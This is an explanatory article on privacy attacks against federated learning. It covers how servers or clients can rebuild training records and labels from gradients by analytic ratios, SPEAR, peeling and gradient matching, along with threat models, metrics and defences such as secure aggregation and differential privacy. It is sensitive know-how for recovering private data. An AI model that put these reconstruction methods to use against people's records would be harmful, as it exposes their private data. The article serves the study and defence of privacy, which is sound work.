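# Confidentiality attacks on federated learning: leakage during training and leakage from the finished model

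## What does federated learning send, and who can see it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not pool. A server sends the current model to these parties, usually called clients, which can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model a little on its own records, and the server merges what the clients send back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their examples were a phone keyboard that predicts the next word and a photo app that predicts which pictures people will look at again. Both need data that few people would want to upload, such as typed text, which includes passwords and private messages.

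In federated learning, each client keeps its records and sends back an update, which is either a gradient or a change in the model's weights. The privacy case for the method is that an update reveals less than the data. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never hold more information than the records behind it, by a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality, and will generally hold much less. The theorem still allows an update to hold as much information as the records. In a footnote, they describe a simple text model whose update shows exactly which words a user has typed. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) concede in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, that the basic method carries no formal guarantee of privacy.

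### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent and colleagues divide into five steps. The server first picks clients from those that qualify; a phone may have to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, for example. The server sends the chosen clients the current weights (the numbers that make up the model) and a training program. Each client computes an update on its own data. The server then sums or averages the updates into an aggregate and applies it to the shared model. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that one Japanese language model for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round.

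What the client computes in the third step depends on the protocol. Every model has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are on given records. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step against the gradient, which the client usually computes on a batch, a small set of records:

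$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $b$ for the batch, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

In the simpler of the two standard protocols, FedSGD, client $k$ computes a single gradient $g_k$ at the current model $w_t$ and sends it. The server weights each gradient by the client's number of records $n_k$, as a share of the total $n$, and takes one step:

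$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

McMahan and colleagues had the client compute this gradient over all of its data. Attack studies often compute it over one batch of $B$ records instead, for example *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026). $B$ matters a great deal when interpreting their results, because a batch's gradient combines the contributions of all its records.

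FedAvg, the other protocol, saves communication. The client repeats the local step many times, going over its data $E$ times in batches of $B$, and only then reports its new weights $w^k_{t+1}$. The server averages them:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

A client with 600 records, batches of 50 and 20 passes takes $20 \times 600 / 50 = 240$ local steps. The server knows $w_t$, so it can subtract $w_t$ from the weights the client returns to get the client's total change. After one step, that change is the gradient times $-\eta$, and FedAvg reduces to FedSGD. After 240 steps, it is a sum of 240 such terms, and all but the first gradient were computed at intermediate weights that never left the client. In their survey of privacy attacks, *The Federation Strikes Back*, Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) count this as a privacy side benefit of FedAvg.

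An attack that works on FedSGD may therefore not work on FedAvg, and much of the attack literature tests FedSGD, which is easier to attack. *Cascading Gradient Inversion*, *No More Guessing* (2026) and *MAUI* (2025) all assume FedSGD, but FedAvg and its variants are among the most popular algorithms in practice.

### Different federations

The number and kind of clients also affect what an attacker can learn. Cross-device training runs on phones and other consumer devices, up to billions of them, which are available only intermittently. Cross-silo training joins organisations, typically 2 to 100, which the server can identify and include in every round. A hospital may therefore send hundreds of updates on the same patients, and averaging hides each update among those of only a few institutions. A phone takes part rarely, and its update is averaged with many others. In one English Gboard model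 that Daly and colleagues describe, no phone could have joined more than 8 of 5,000 rounds.

Federated learning settings also differ in how the clients' data fit together. In horizontal federated learning, the clients hold the same kinds of facts about different people, as when several hospitals each have records of their own patients. In vertical federated learning, they hold different facts about the same people, as when a bank and a retailer in the same city have many customers in common.

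Vertical parties exchange intermediate results of the computation, while horizontal clients exchange updates to a whole model. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) explains that vertical parties must also cooperate for each prediction, since each holds only its part of the model. The formulas for FedSGD and FedAvg above describe the horizontal case, as do most of the studies covered in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022).

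### Three views of the same training run

The most detailed view shows the individual update each client sent in each round. A server that receives updates in the clear has this view and generally knows which client sent each update.

The next view consists of aggregates and intermediate models, which are nearly equivalent. Under plain FedSGD or FedAvg, the difference between two successive models, $w_{t+1} - w_t$, is the aggregate for that round, so anyone who holds both models can compute it. The narrowest view is of the finished model alone, through its answers to queries or its weights.

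One defence is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. Each client masks its update, and the masks cancel when the updates are added together. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the server can tell that someone in the group typed a given word, but not who.

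Differential privacy (DP) adds calibrated random noise so that, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record or one person, and any set $S$ of possible outputs of the training procedure $\mathcal{A}$,

$$P[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Ignoring the small allowance $\delta$, one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about 2.7 when epsilon is 1 and about 22,000 when epsilon is 10.

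| Attacker | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Passive server | Single updates, or only aggregates under secure aggregation; every intermediate model | Nothing |
| Malicious server | The same | The model it sends out, and sometimes the protocol |
| Another client | The model in each round it joins, and its own data | Its own update |
| Eavesdropper | Whatever crosses the network unencrypted | Nothing, if it only listens |
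| User of the deployed model | The finished model, by query or by its weights | Only the queries |

A passive, or honest-but-curious, server follows the protocol and studies what it receives. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, consider an intruder who can store and analyse everything that reaches the server but cannot deploy new code there. Clients cannot detect a passive server, because it sends them the same messages as an honest one. A malicious server changes something, most often the weights it sends to clients, so that their updates reveal more. *No More Guessing* relies on clients applying the weights they receive without checking them.

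An attack described as passive can assume a power that an attack described as malicious does without. *ARES* (2026) classes manipulating the model's architecture as an active attack by a malicious server. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) calls its server honest-but-curious, even though that server prescribes the architecture before training starts and includes components that make clients' images easier to recover. The paper's justification is that choosing the architecture is part of the server's normal job and that the added components improve the model. That may be true, but it doesn't make clients any safer. *No More Guessing* assumes a malicious server that can change the model's weights but not its architecture.

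Clients can also be attackers. In a federation of two hospitals, each can subtract its own contribution from the average and recover the other's update, up to a scaling factor. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because it reveals the sum. A phone among 6,500 can't isolate another phone's update this way, and it has access only to the few rounds it joins.

Ordinary encryption of the connection stops an eavesdropper on the network from reading updates, intermediate models or the finished model, but it doesn't protect them from the server at the other end. Users of the deployed model see the least, but there may be hundreds of millions of them. Avent and colleagues note that someone who fully compromises a user's device can read the model's weights (white-box access), while others can only query the model and read its answers (black-box access).

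In Google's older Gboard system, phones computed gradients and uploaded them. In the new system, which Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, phones upload encrypted training records to trusted execution environments, where all training happens. These environments are server processors that shield running code and its data from the machine's operator and let outsiders verify which code is running. The operator can see the results that published programs release and which uploads went into each round, but not any client's update.

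This removes the most detailed view as long as the hardware stays secure, but a breach could expose more. Avent and colleagues argued in 2019 that clients should much rather send gradients than raw examples to such hardware, because a breach would then expose less. Zachary Garrett and Daniel Ramage co-wrote both papers. The new paper acknowledges that the current generation of this hardware has known security limits.

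### When leakage happens, and what "inference" means

Training-time leakage is what someone can learn from the updates, aggregates and intermediate models exchanged during training. Inference-time leakage is what someone can learn from the finished model. The server and the clients can exploit training-time leakage, and they usually get the finished model too. An ordinary user has access only to the finished model.

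In machine learning, "inference" usually means running a trained model to get a prediction, but in privacy research it means deducing a hidden fact. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists the "inference attack" under the "inference phase", but adds that such attacks may also occur during learning. An inference attack is any attack that deduces private facts, whether during training or afterwards. For example, a server that works out from updates whether a patient's record was in a hospital's data is carrying out an inference attack, and the leakage is training-time leakage.

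### What attackers are after

Security engineers classify attacks by what they damage. Confidentiality means that information stays hidden from people who should not learn it, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model or its results, and availability means that the system keeps working for those who need it. Abad and colleagues class inference attacks as attacks on confidentiality. They class poisoning, in which a client corrupts the model through bad data or bad updates, as an attack on integrity and availability.

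Confidentiality attacks have four main goals:

- **Reconstruction** rebuilds training records, such as a photo or a sentence. Gradient inversion does this from an update. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) separates reconstruction from model inversion, which yields only a generic example of a class: a typical face, say, and not a particular photo.
- **Membership inference** decides whether a given record or person was in the training data. That can be harmful by itself if the model was trained on patients with one disease.
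- **Property inference** learns a fact about a dataset as a whole, such as the share of one demographic group.
- **Model extraction** copies a model's behaviour or weights without permission, often by querying it and studying the predictions. Clients in horizontal training receive the weights anyway, so extraction is mainly a matter for outsiders.

### How researchers measure success

Studies of reconstruction attacks often give the share of a batch that the attack recovers as their main result, but they count recovered images differently, so the same percentage in two papers may describe quite different results. Zhao and colleagues report that some studies count images above a similarity threshold, while others count reconstructions that show one image without another laid over it. *MAUI* counts the distinct internal representations of images that the attack extracts from the gradient and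 divides by the batch size.

Image similarity has its own scores. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images pixel by pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a mean squared error MSE between the images, *Gradients Stand-in for Defending Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2024) gives it as

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means that the reconstruction is closer to the original. At 30 decibels the typical error is about 8 grey levels per pixel. At 16 decibels, a threshold that Zhao and colleagues cite for counting an image as leaked, the error is about 40 grey levels, and the reconstruction is a rough likeness at best. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares how a pre-trained neural network responds to the two images. It is closer to human judgement than PSNR, and a lower score means a closer match. *MAUI* reports several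 scores together with sample images, on the ground that no single metric captures what a person would recognise. A reconstruction that scores poorly can still leak useful information. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which reconstructions with a PSNR below 12 decibels improved the accuracy of models trained on them.

ROUGE is a common score for text. It measures overlap with the original in single words, word pairs or the longest shared sequence, and it treats all words alike. If the original is "the patient has diabetes" and the attack returns "the patient has asthma", three of the four words match and the score is high, even though the attack got the one sensitive word wrong.

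Accuracy is a misleading measure of membership inference. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but A is a serious breach for some people, while B is practically useless.

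They therefore propose to fix a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members) and report the true-positive rate (the share of members it finds). One simple attack on an image classifier guesses "member" whenever the loss on a record is low. It had an accuracy of 60% but found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats the stricter measure as the convention in recent work.

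The reliability of an attack with a good score on that measure still depends on how many candidates are members. Suppose an attack finds 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If half the candidates are members, as in most test sets, it correctly flags ten candidates for each one it flags wrongly. If only one candidate in a thousand is a member, it wrongly flags about a hundred for each one it flags correctly.

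## Why does a gradient reveal the data behind it?

In one common kind of layer, a server can turn part of an update back into a record with a single division. The layer is called fully connected because each of its neurons receives every number in the input. For a record $x$, which is a list of numbers such as pixel values, a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ (a constant that training also adjusts) computes

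$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

Many networks then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron fires for a record when $z$ is positive.

Let $c$ be the rate at which the loss changes as $z$ changes. If the $k$-th weight goes up a little, $z$ goes up by $x_k$ times as much. If the bias goes up a little, $z$ goes up by exactly as much. The chain rule of calculus therefore gives

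$$\nabla_w \ell = c\,x, \qquad \nabla_b \ell = c, \qquad \frac{\nabla_w \ell}{\nabla_b \ell} = x$$

The client sends both gradients, so the server can divide one by the other to recover $x$. The server doesn't need to know $c$, because it cancels whenever it is not zero. If the neuron doesn't fire, its output stays at 0 under small changes, so $c$ is zero and the neuron reveals nothing. In the first layer, $x$ is the record itself. In a later layer, it is the network's internal representation of the record. Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, trace the technique to papers by Phong and colleagues in 2017 and Geiping and colleagues in 2020.

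### How a batch mixes records

In a batch's gradient, the contributions of all the records add up. If $c_i$ is the value of $c$ for record $i$ (including the division by the batch size), the two gradients of one neuron are

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = \sum_i c_i\,x_i, \qquad \nabla_b \mathcal{L} = \sum_i c_i$$

Only records that activate the neuron contribute to these sums. If just one does, the ratio still equals that record, however large the batch. If several do, the ratio is a mixture of them.

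For example, suppose a batch has two records, $x_1 = (3, 1, 2)$ and $x_2 = (1, 4, 0)$. Neuron A fires only for $x_1$, with $c = 0.5$. Neuron B fires for both, with $c = 0.2$ for $x_1$ and $c = -0.4$ for $x_2$.

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | (1.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 | (3, 1, 2) |
| Neuron B | (0.2, −1.4, 0.4) | −0.2 | (−1, 7, −2) |
| Neuron B without the share of $x_1$ | (−0.4, −1.6, 0) | −0.4 | (1, 4, 0) |

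The server recovers $x_1$ from neuron A. Neuron B's ratio is $-x_1 + 2x_2$, a mixture of two records rather than a real one. The coefficients in such a mixture always sum to one, but some can be negative, because raising $z$ may raise the loss on one record and lower it on another. Negative coefficients can put the mixture outside the possible range of the data, as they do here if the numbers are pixel values.

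Once the server has $x_1$, it can subtract that record's share from neuron B's gradients, and the ratio of the remaining gradients is $x_2$. To subtract that share, it needs to know that $x_1$ contributed with $c = 0.2$. The server can compute $c$ by running $x_1$ through its copy of the model, but it also needs the record's label (the correct answer, such as "cat") because the loss depends on it.

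### Reading labels from the last layer

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the score of class $j$ is $p_j - 1$ if $j$ is the correct class and $p_j$ otherwise. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the gradient is negative for the correct class and positive for every other class. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the second is correct, the gradients are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.3.

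Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) used this rule in *iDLG* to read the label of a single record. Clients send weight gradients rather than score gradients, but in the last layer each class's weight gradient is its score gradient times the same input vector. The correct class's weight gradient therefore points the opposite way from all the others. With this rule, they recovered the right label in all 1,000 runs on each of three image datasets. An earlier method, which guessed the image and label together by matching gradients, got between 79% and 90% of the labels right. The rule holds for any network trained with this loss, at any stage of training, but only when the gradient comes from one record.

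For a batch, the last layer's bias gradient is the average of the records' score gradients. A negative entry still proves that the class is present, since only a record of that class can contribute a negative term. However, *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) points out that a class can be present without its entry being negative. Suppose one record belongs to class 1 and the model gives that class a probability of 0.7, which contributes −0.3. If a second record belongs to class 2 but the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.6, that record contributes +0.6, and the average for class 1 is +0.15.

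Labels are easiest to count before training begins. An untrained model with $N$ classes gives each a probability of about $1/N$, so the bias gradient for a class with $n_j$ records in a batch of $B$ is about $1/N - n_j/B$. With 10 classes and a batch of 64, an entry of −0.0875 means that 12 records belong to that class. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024) lists the restrictions of earlier batch methods. GradInversion assumes that no label occurs twice, RLG finds which classes are present but not how often each occurs, and LLG and ZLG require neurons with non-negative outputs. iRLG works well only on untrained models.

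The RLU method replaces $1/N$ with an estimate of the probability the current model gives each wrong class. The server makes this estimate with a small dataset of its own, then finds the label counts that best fit the observed gradient. For clients that train for several local epochs, the server also simulates how these probabilities change during training.

On untrained models, with batches of 32 to 256, RLU recovered at least 99.6% of labels after one local epoch and at least 90% after ten. When RLU used 5 examples per class instead of 100, its accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points. But once the model was 80% accurate, RLU recovered only about 80% of labels. A model that is nearly always right has gradients close to zero, so small errors in the estimate matter more.

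Aggregation also hides label counts. Perifanis and Pavlidis fine-tuned only the last layer of a pre-trained sketch classifier with ten classes. The server recovered the full set of labels from one client's update on five drawings, but only for a narrow range of one of the attack's settings. Its accuracy at recovering label counts from an aggregate was 87.5% with one client and 75% with five or ten, which is below the 80% it would have scored by guessing equal counts for every class. This was a small demonstration for a summer school, so it is weak evidence about what a stronger method could recover from the same aggregate.

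### The limit on isolating records

The simplest attack on a batch recovers the records that individual neurons isolate. A neuron isolates a record when it fires for that record and no other in the batch. Diana and colleagues show that geometry limits how many records any such attack can recover. A neuron fires only for records on one side of the flat boundary $w \cdot x + b = 0$, so to isolate a record, this boundary must separate it from the rest of the batch. That is possible only for records at the corners of the batch's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the records.

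If each record is a single number, the records lie along a line. A cut can isolate only the smallest or the largest record, so an isolation attack can recover at most two distinct records from any batch, however many neurons the layer has.

With more numbers per record, more of the batch lies on the outside. For $n$ random records of $d$ numbers each, Diana and colleagues bound the expected number that isolation can recover:

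| Distribution of the records | Growth of the upper bound |
|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | $n^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$ |
| Uniform in a cube | $(\log n)^{d-1}$ |
| Normal (Gaussian) | $(\log n)^{(d-1)/2}$ |

When each record has three numbers and the records are distributed uniformly in a ball, the bound grows like the square root of the batch size. For any fixed $d$, the recoverable share of the batch tends to zero as the batch grows. The result matters most for tables with few columns, such as some clinical or financial records. For images with thousands of pixels, the formulas rule out very little at ordinary batch sizes. But Diana and colleagues note that real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, which may lower the bound.

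The limit applies only to attacks that rely on isolation in the original batch. The paper's own attack avoids it by using a malicious server that alters the model over several rounds, but a passive server can also avoid it.

### SPEAR and SPEAR++

Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, recover whole batches without isolating any record. Their attack uses all the neurons of a layer at once. Let $X$ be the batch, with one record per row, and let $C$ hold the values of $c$, with one row per neuron and one column per record. The layer's weight gradient $G$ is their product. For the example above,

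$$G = CX = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.2 & -1.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row of $G$ is a combination of the same $B$ records, even though the layer may have thousands of neurons and inputs. The rank of $G$, the number of independent rows, is therefore at most $B$. The server can normally read the batch size from this rank.

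Standard linear algebra can factor $G$ as $LR$, where $L$ and $R$ have the same sizes as $C$ and $X$. But infinitely many such pairs exist, because $LQ$ and $Q^{-1}R$ also multiply to $G$ for any invertible matrix $Q$. The attacker needs to find the one $Q$ for which $LQ = C$ and $Q^{-1}R = X$.

ReLU supplies the missing clue. In a newly initialised network, each neuron fires for roughly half the records, so about half the entries of $C$ are exactly zero. A mixture of several columns of $C$ has far fewer zeros than a true column. *SPEAR* searches for the true columns as follows:

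1. Pick $B - 1$ neurons at random and find the direction $q$ for which $Lq$ is zero at all of them. If none of these neurons fires for some record, $Lq$ is that record's column of $C$, up to scale.
2. Keep $q$ only if $Lq$ is also zero at many other neurons.
3. Repeat until there are at least $B$ candidates, and choose the $B$ that give the most zeros.
4. Use the bias gradient to fix the scale, compute the records, and check that they would make the right neurons fire. If they don't, swap in other candidates.

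The method recovered 99% of batches of 20 images essentially without error, even for ImageNet photographs of 720 by 720 pixels, and took under three minutes per batch. The attacker needs neither labels nor knowledge of what the data look like. The first step is the difficult one, because each extra record roughly doubles the work. In a batch of $B$ records, the chance that none of $B - 1$ given neurons fires for a particular record is $1/2^{B-1}$. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 tries on average. With 200 neurons per layer and a cap of two billion tries, the share of batches recovered fell from 99% at 20 records to 63% at 24.

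Dimitrov and colleagues made the random search easier by first running a gradient-matching attack, whose rough images suggested which neurons were silent for which record. In a small trial, the combination recovered six of ten batches of 100 records. *SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random search. It starts from a random direction $q$ of length one and adjusts it step by step to minimise the sum of the absolute values in $Lq$, which favours vectors with many zeros. This problem is known in signal processing as dictionary learning, and good methods for it already existed.

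With a million random starts and a layer of 1,000 neurons, *SPEAR++* recovered every batch of 65 small photographs, 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 150. For batches of 210, it recovered 7% with one optimiser and 77% with a simpler one. The largest batch the attack could recover grew a little more slowly than the number of neurons.

*SPEAR++* also works on some FedAvg updates, so taking several local steps doesn't by itself protect a client. In one test, each client had 150 records and took 75 local steps (15 passes over the data in batches of 30), with a learning rate of 0.01 and a layer of 4,000 neurons. The attack recovered 92% of these datasets by a looser standard, which required an average PSNR of at least 25 decibels, or a typical error of about 14 grey levels per pixel.

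### Peeling a batch one layer at a time

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, by Saeed Shariati and Mohsen Alambardar Meybodi (September 2026), uses the simple ratio and applies the subtraction from the worked example to whole batches. Removing the isolated records leaves a gradient of the same form over a smaller batch, in which other neurons may now isolate a record. Each pass removes some corners of the records' convex hull, and records that were inside become corners. If the records are points on a line, the attack can recover the two end points, then the next two, and so on, provided that some neuron's boundary falls in each gap.

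In each pass, the server computes the ratio for every neuron and can discard results outside the range of the data. It merges identical results, since several neurons may isolate the same record, and tests which of the remaining candidates are real records. It then subtracts the gradient that those records would have produced. The server stops when a pass finds nothing new.

Shariati and Meybodi call this test certification. It is essential because subtracting a false record would corrupt every later ratio. The server runs a candidate through its own copy of the model and predicts, for each possible label, the value of $c$ at the neurons that produced the candidate. If the candidate is real and isolated, its $c$ must equal the remaining bias gradient at those neurons. The correct label gives an exact match, so the test also identifies the label needed for the subtraction. A mixture of records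 doesn't match under any label. With random weights, the probability that two labels fit equally well is zero, and every recovered record had the correct label on all eight datasets in the study. This method attaches a label to each record, while methods that use the last layer can only count the labels in a batch.

The procedure closely resembles the decoding of Luby Transform codes, a kind of erasure code, which lets a receiver rebuild a message when part of the transmission is lost. The sender transmits check bits, each of which combines a random subset of the message bits. The receiver finds a check bit that depends on only one unknown message bit, recovers that message bit, cancels it from all other check bits, and repeats. In the attack, records correspond to message bits and neurons to check bits.

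The designer of a code chooses the subsets at random and can prove how many check bits are enough. That proof doesn't carry over to a network, where the weights and the data determine which records make a neuron fire. If every neuron fired for each record with probability one half, independently, the chance that a given neuron isolated a record in a batch of 100 would be about $10^{-28}$, and the attack would almost never start. In practice, some neurons fire for nearly every record, but others fire only for unusual ones, and these provide the first isolated records.

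A passive server that only observed one round recovered the following shares of records, on average over several runs:

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
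| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Shariati and Meybodi summarise this as 94–100% recovery on image benchmarks at batch sizes up to 128, but at 128 that range holds only for ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

Recovery drops sharply as batch size grows because the attack tends either to keep finding records or to stall early. In one batch of 256, it found 17 records in the first pass, then 18, 13, 10 and 3, and then none. Isolation alone would have recovered only the first 17, and subtraction raised the total to 61, or 24% of the batch. The first records recovered were atypical, such as unusually dark photographs, because these activate neurons that rarely activate otherwise. An average recovery rate therefore understates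 the risk for a person whose record is unusual.

These results hold only when the client uses FedSGD and the network begins with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU. Many image models begin with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture. Shariati and Meybodi leave FedAvg and convolutional first layers to future work. The passive tests used random initial weights, as at the start of training, in a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. All calculations used 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than those in most training, and rounding errors could build up over repeated subtractions. In an active variant, a malicious server adjusts the first layer's biases to suit peeling and recovers over 90% of batches of several hundred records on many of the datasets.

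The peeling study presents its passive attack as an advance on *SPEAR++*, which fails at a batch size of 150 with the same number of neurons. But *SPEAR++* reports the share of batches it recovers whole, while the peeling study reports the share of records. *SPEAR++* also recovered every batch of 150 when the layer had 4,000 neurons, and it includes results for FedAvg. Peeling does seem to recover more from a narrow layer, and it can recover part of a batch with certainty even when it can't recover the rest.

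### When neurons are never silent

Peeling and both versions of SPEAR depend on ReLU's exact zeros. Some networks use other functions, such as LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero. Every record then contributes to every neuron, so no neuron isolates a single record. The ratios still narrow down the records, because the coefficients in each mixture sum to one. In the worked example, the ratios (3, 1, 2) and (−1, 7, −2) both lie on the line through the two records. A server that knew only that line would have to find one unknown number per record instead of three.

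In general, the ratios from a layer reveal a flat surface, or affine subspace, of at most $B - 1$ dimensions that contains the whole batch. For a batch of 32 small colour photographs, the server then has to find at most 31 numbers per photograph instead of 3,072 pixel values. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, add this constraint to gradient matching, which adjusts made-up inputs until they produce the observed gradient. One version of their attack searches only inside the subspace, and another penalises inputs that lie outside it. They compare the affine subspace with the slightly larger linear subspace used in earlier attacks, which has to pass through the origin.

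In a trained three-layer network with LeakyReLU, the constraint helped considerably. On batches of 128 images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it gave an LPIPS score of 0.092 (lower is better), compared with 0.406 for plain gradient matching and 0.274 for the Cocktail Party Attack, an older method that separates mixed records. With ReLU, the older method did better, scoring 0.275 against 0.664 for the new one. At most ten neurons in that network's second layer were active, too few to determine the subspace there. Each score is an average over only five batches.

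The server doesn't need the exact batch size either. For batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, assuming a batch size of 32 improved one version of the attack's score from 0.161 to 0.034 (lower is better), mostly because duplicate reconstructions filled the extra slots. The score counts only the best 16 reconstructions, so the attacker must be able to recognise the bad ones.

Bouros and Liavas also attacked VGG-16, an image model with convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers. In this model, the ratios concern the internal representations that reach the first fully connected layer, and the attacker must then convert these into images. When the attacker knew the batch size but not the labels, the Cocktail Party Attack recovered the representations best for batches of 32 or more. With the correct labels, the version that searched only inside the linear subspace did better at every batch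 size. On a similarity scale where 1 means that the recovered and true representations point in exactly the same direction, it scored 0.957 even for batches of 256, compared with 0.614 without labels.

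## Can a passive server rebuild images by matching gradients?

A passive server can often rebuild a small image, or a handful of them, from the gradient of a single training step. It does this by gradient matching, which searches for images that would have produced the gradient the client sent. This method needs neither a fully connected first layer nor silent neurons, so it also works on many convolutional networks where the exact attacks fail. But the search isn't guaranteed to find the right images, and its success depends heavily on how the client trains.

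### How the search works

The server knows the weights $w$, the observed gradient $g$, and the number and size of the images. As Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, the attack then runs as follows:

1. Recover the labels $y$ from the gradient.
2. Fill a batch of made-up images $x'$ with random noise.
3. Run $x'$ through the model and compute the gradient it produces.
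4. Measure the distance between this gradient and the observed one, and add a penalty if the images look unnatural.
5. Work out how this total would change if each pixel changed slightly, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times. Guo and colleagues used 24,000 repetitions.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to suit the images. Gradient matching keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the images:

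$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; D\big(\nabla_w \ell(w; x', y),\, g\big) + \lambda R(x')$$

$D$ is the distance between the two gradients. $R$ is the prior, a penalty that encodes what the attacker expects real images to look like, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

For example, suppose that a record is a single number $x$ and its gradient is $x^2$. The client's record is 3, so it sends 9. A server that starts from a guess of 2 gets a gradient of 4, raises its guess, and ends at 3. If it starts from −2, it ends at −3, which gives the same gradient but is wrong. A prior that excludes negative pixel values would leave only the right answer.

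### Better distances and stronger priors

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient matching in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They compared gradients by squared Euclidean distance, used no prior, and searched for the images and labels together. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) reports that the method accurately reconstructed batches of up to eight images. However, the conditions were favourable. According to *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the network was small, the datasets were simple, and the untrained weights were drawn from an unusually wide range, which made the attack easier. *iDLG* later simplified the search by inferring the label from the gradients first.

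Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues made two changes in 2020. They replaced the Euclidean distance with the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two gradients:

$$D(g', g) = 1 - \frac{\langle g', g\rangle}{\|g'\|\,\|g\|}$$

Gradients shrink as a model improves, so a distance that ignores their length is more stable during training. Their second change was a prior called total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Photographs have many smooth areas, so their total variation is much lower than that of random noise. With these changes, the attack could recover ImageNet photographs from deep networks, but Fan and colleagues list a batch size of one for those tests.

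In 2021, Yin, Mallya and colleagues extended the attack to batches of up to 48 ImageNet photographs with GradInversion. They returned to the Euclidean distance but used a much stronger prior. The prior combined total variation with a penalty on large pixel values and a term that kept several parallel reconstructions close to one another. It also used statistics from batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales intermediate values by their mean and variance over the batch. These means and variances summarise the private images, so reconstructions that reproduce them are more likely to be right. However, Fan and colleagues judge the reconstructions at a batch size of 48 to be of low fidelity.

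Clients don't have to send these statistics, and a designer can replace the layers that produce them. Huang, Gupta and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) that attacks are less effective without this information. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues made the same point in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2023).

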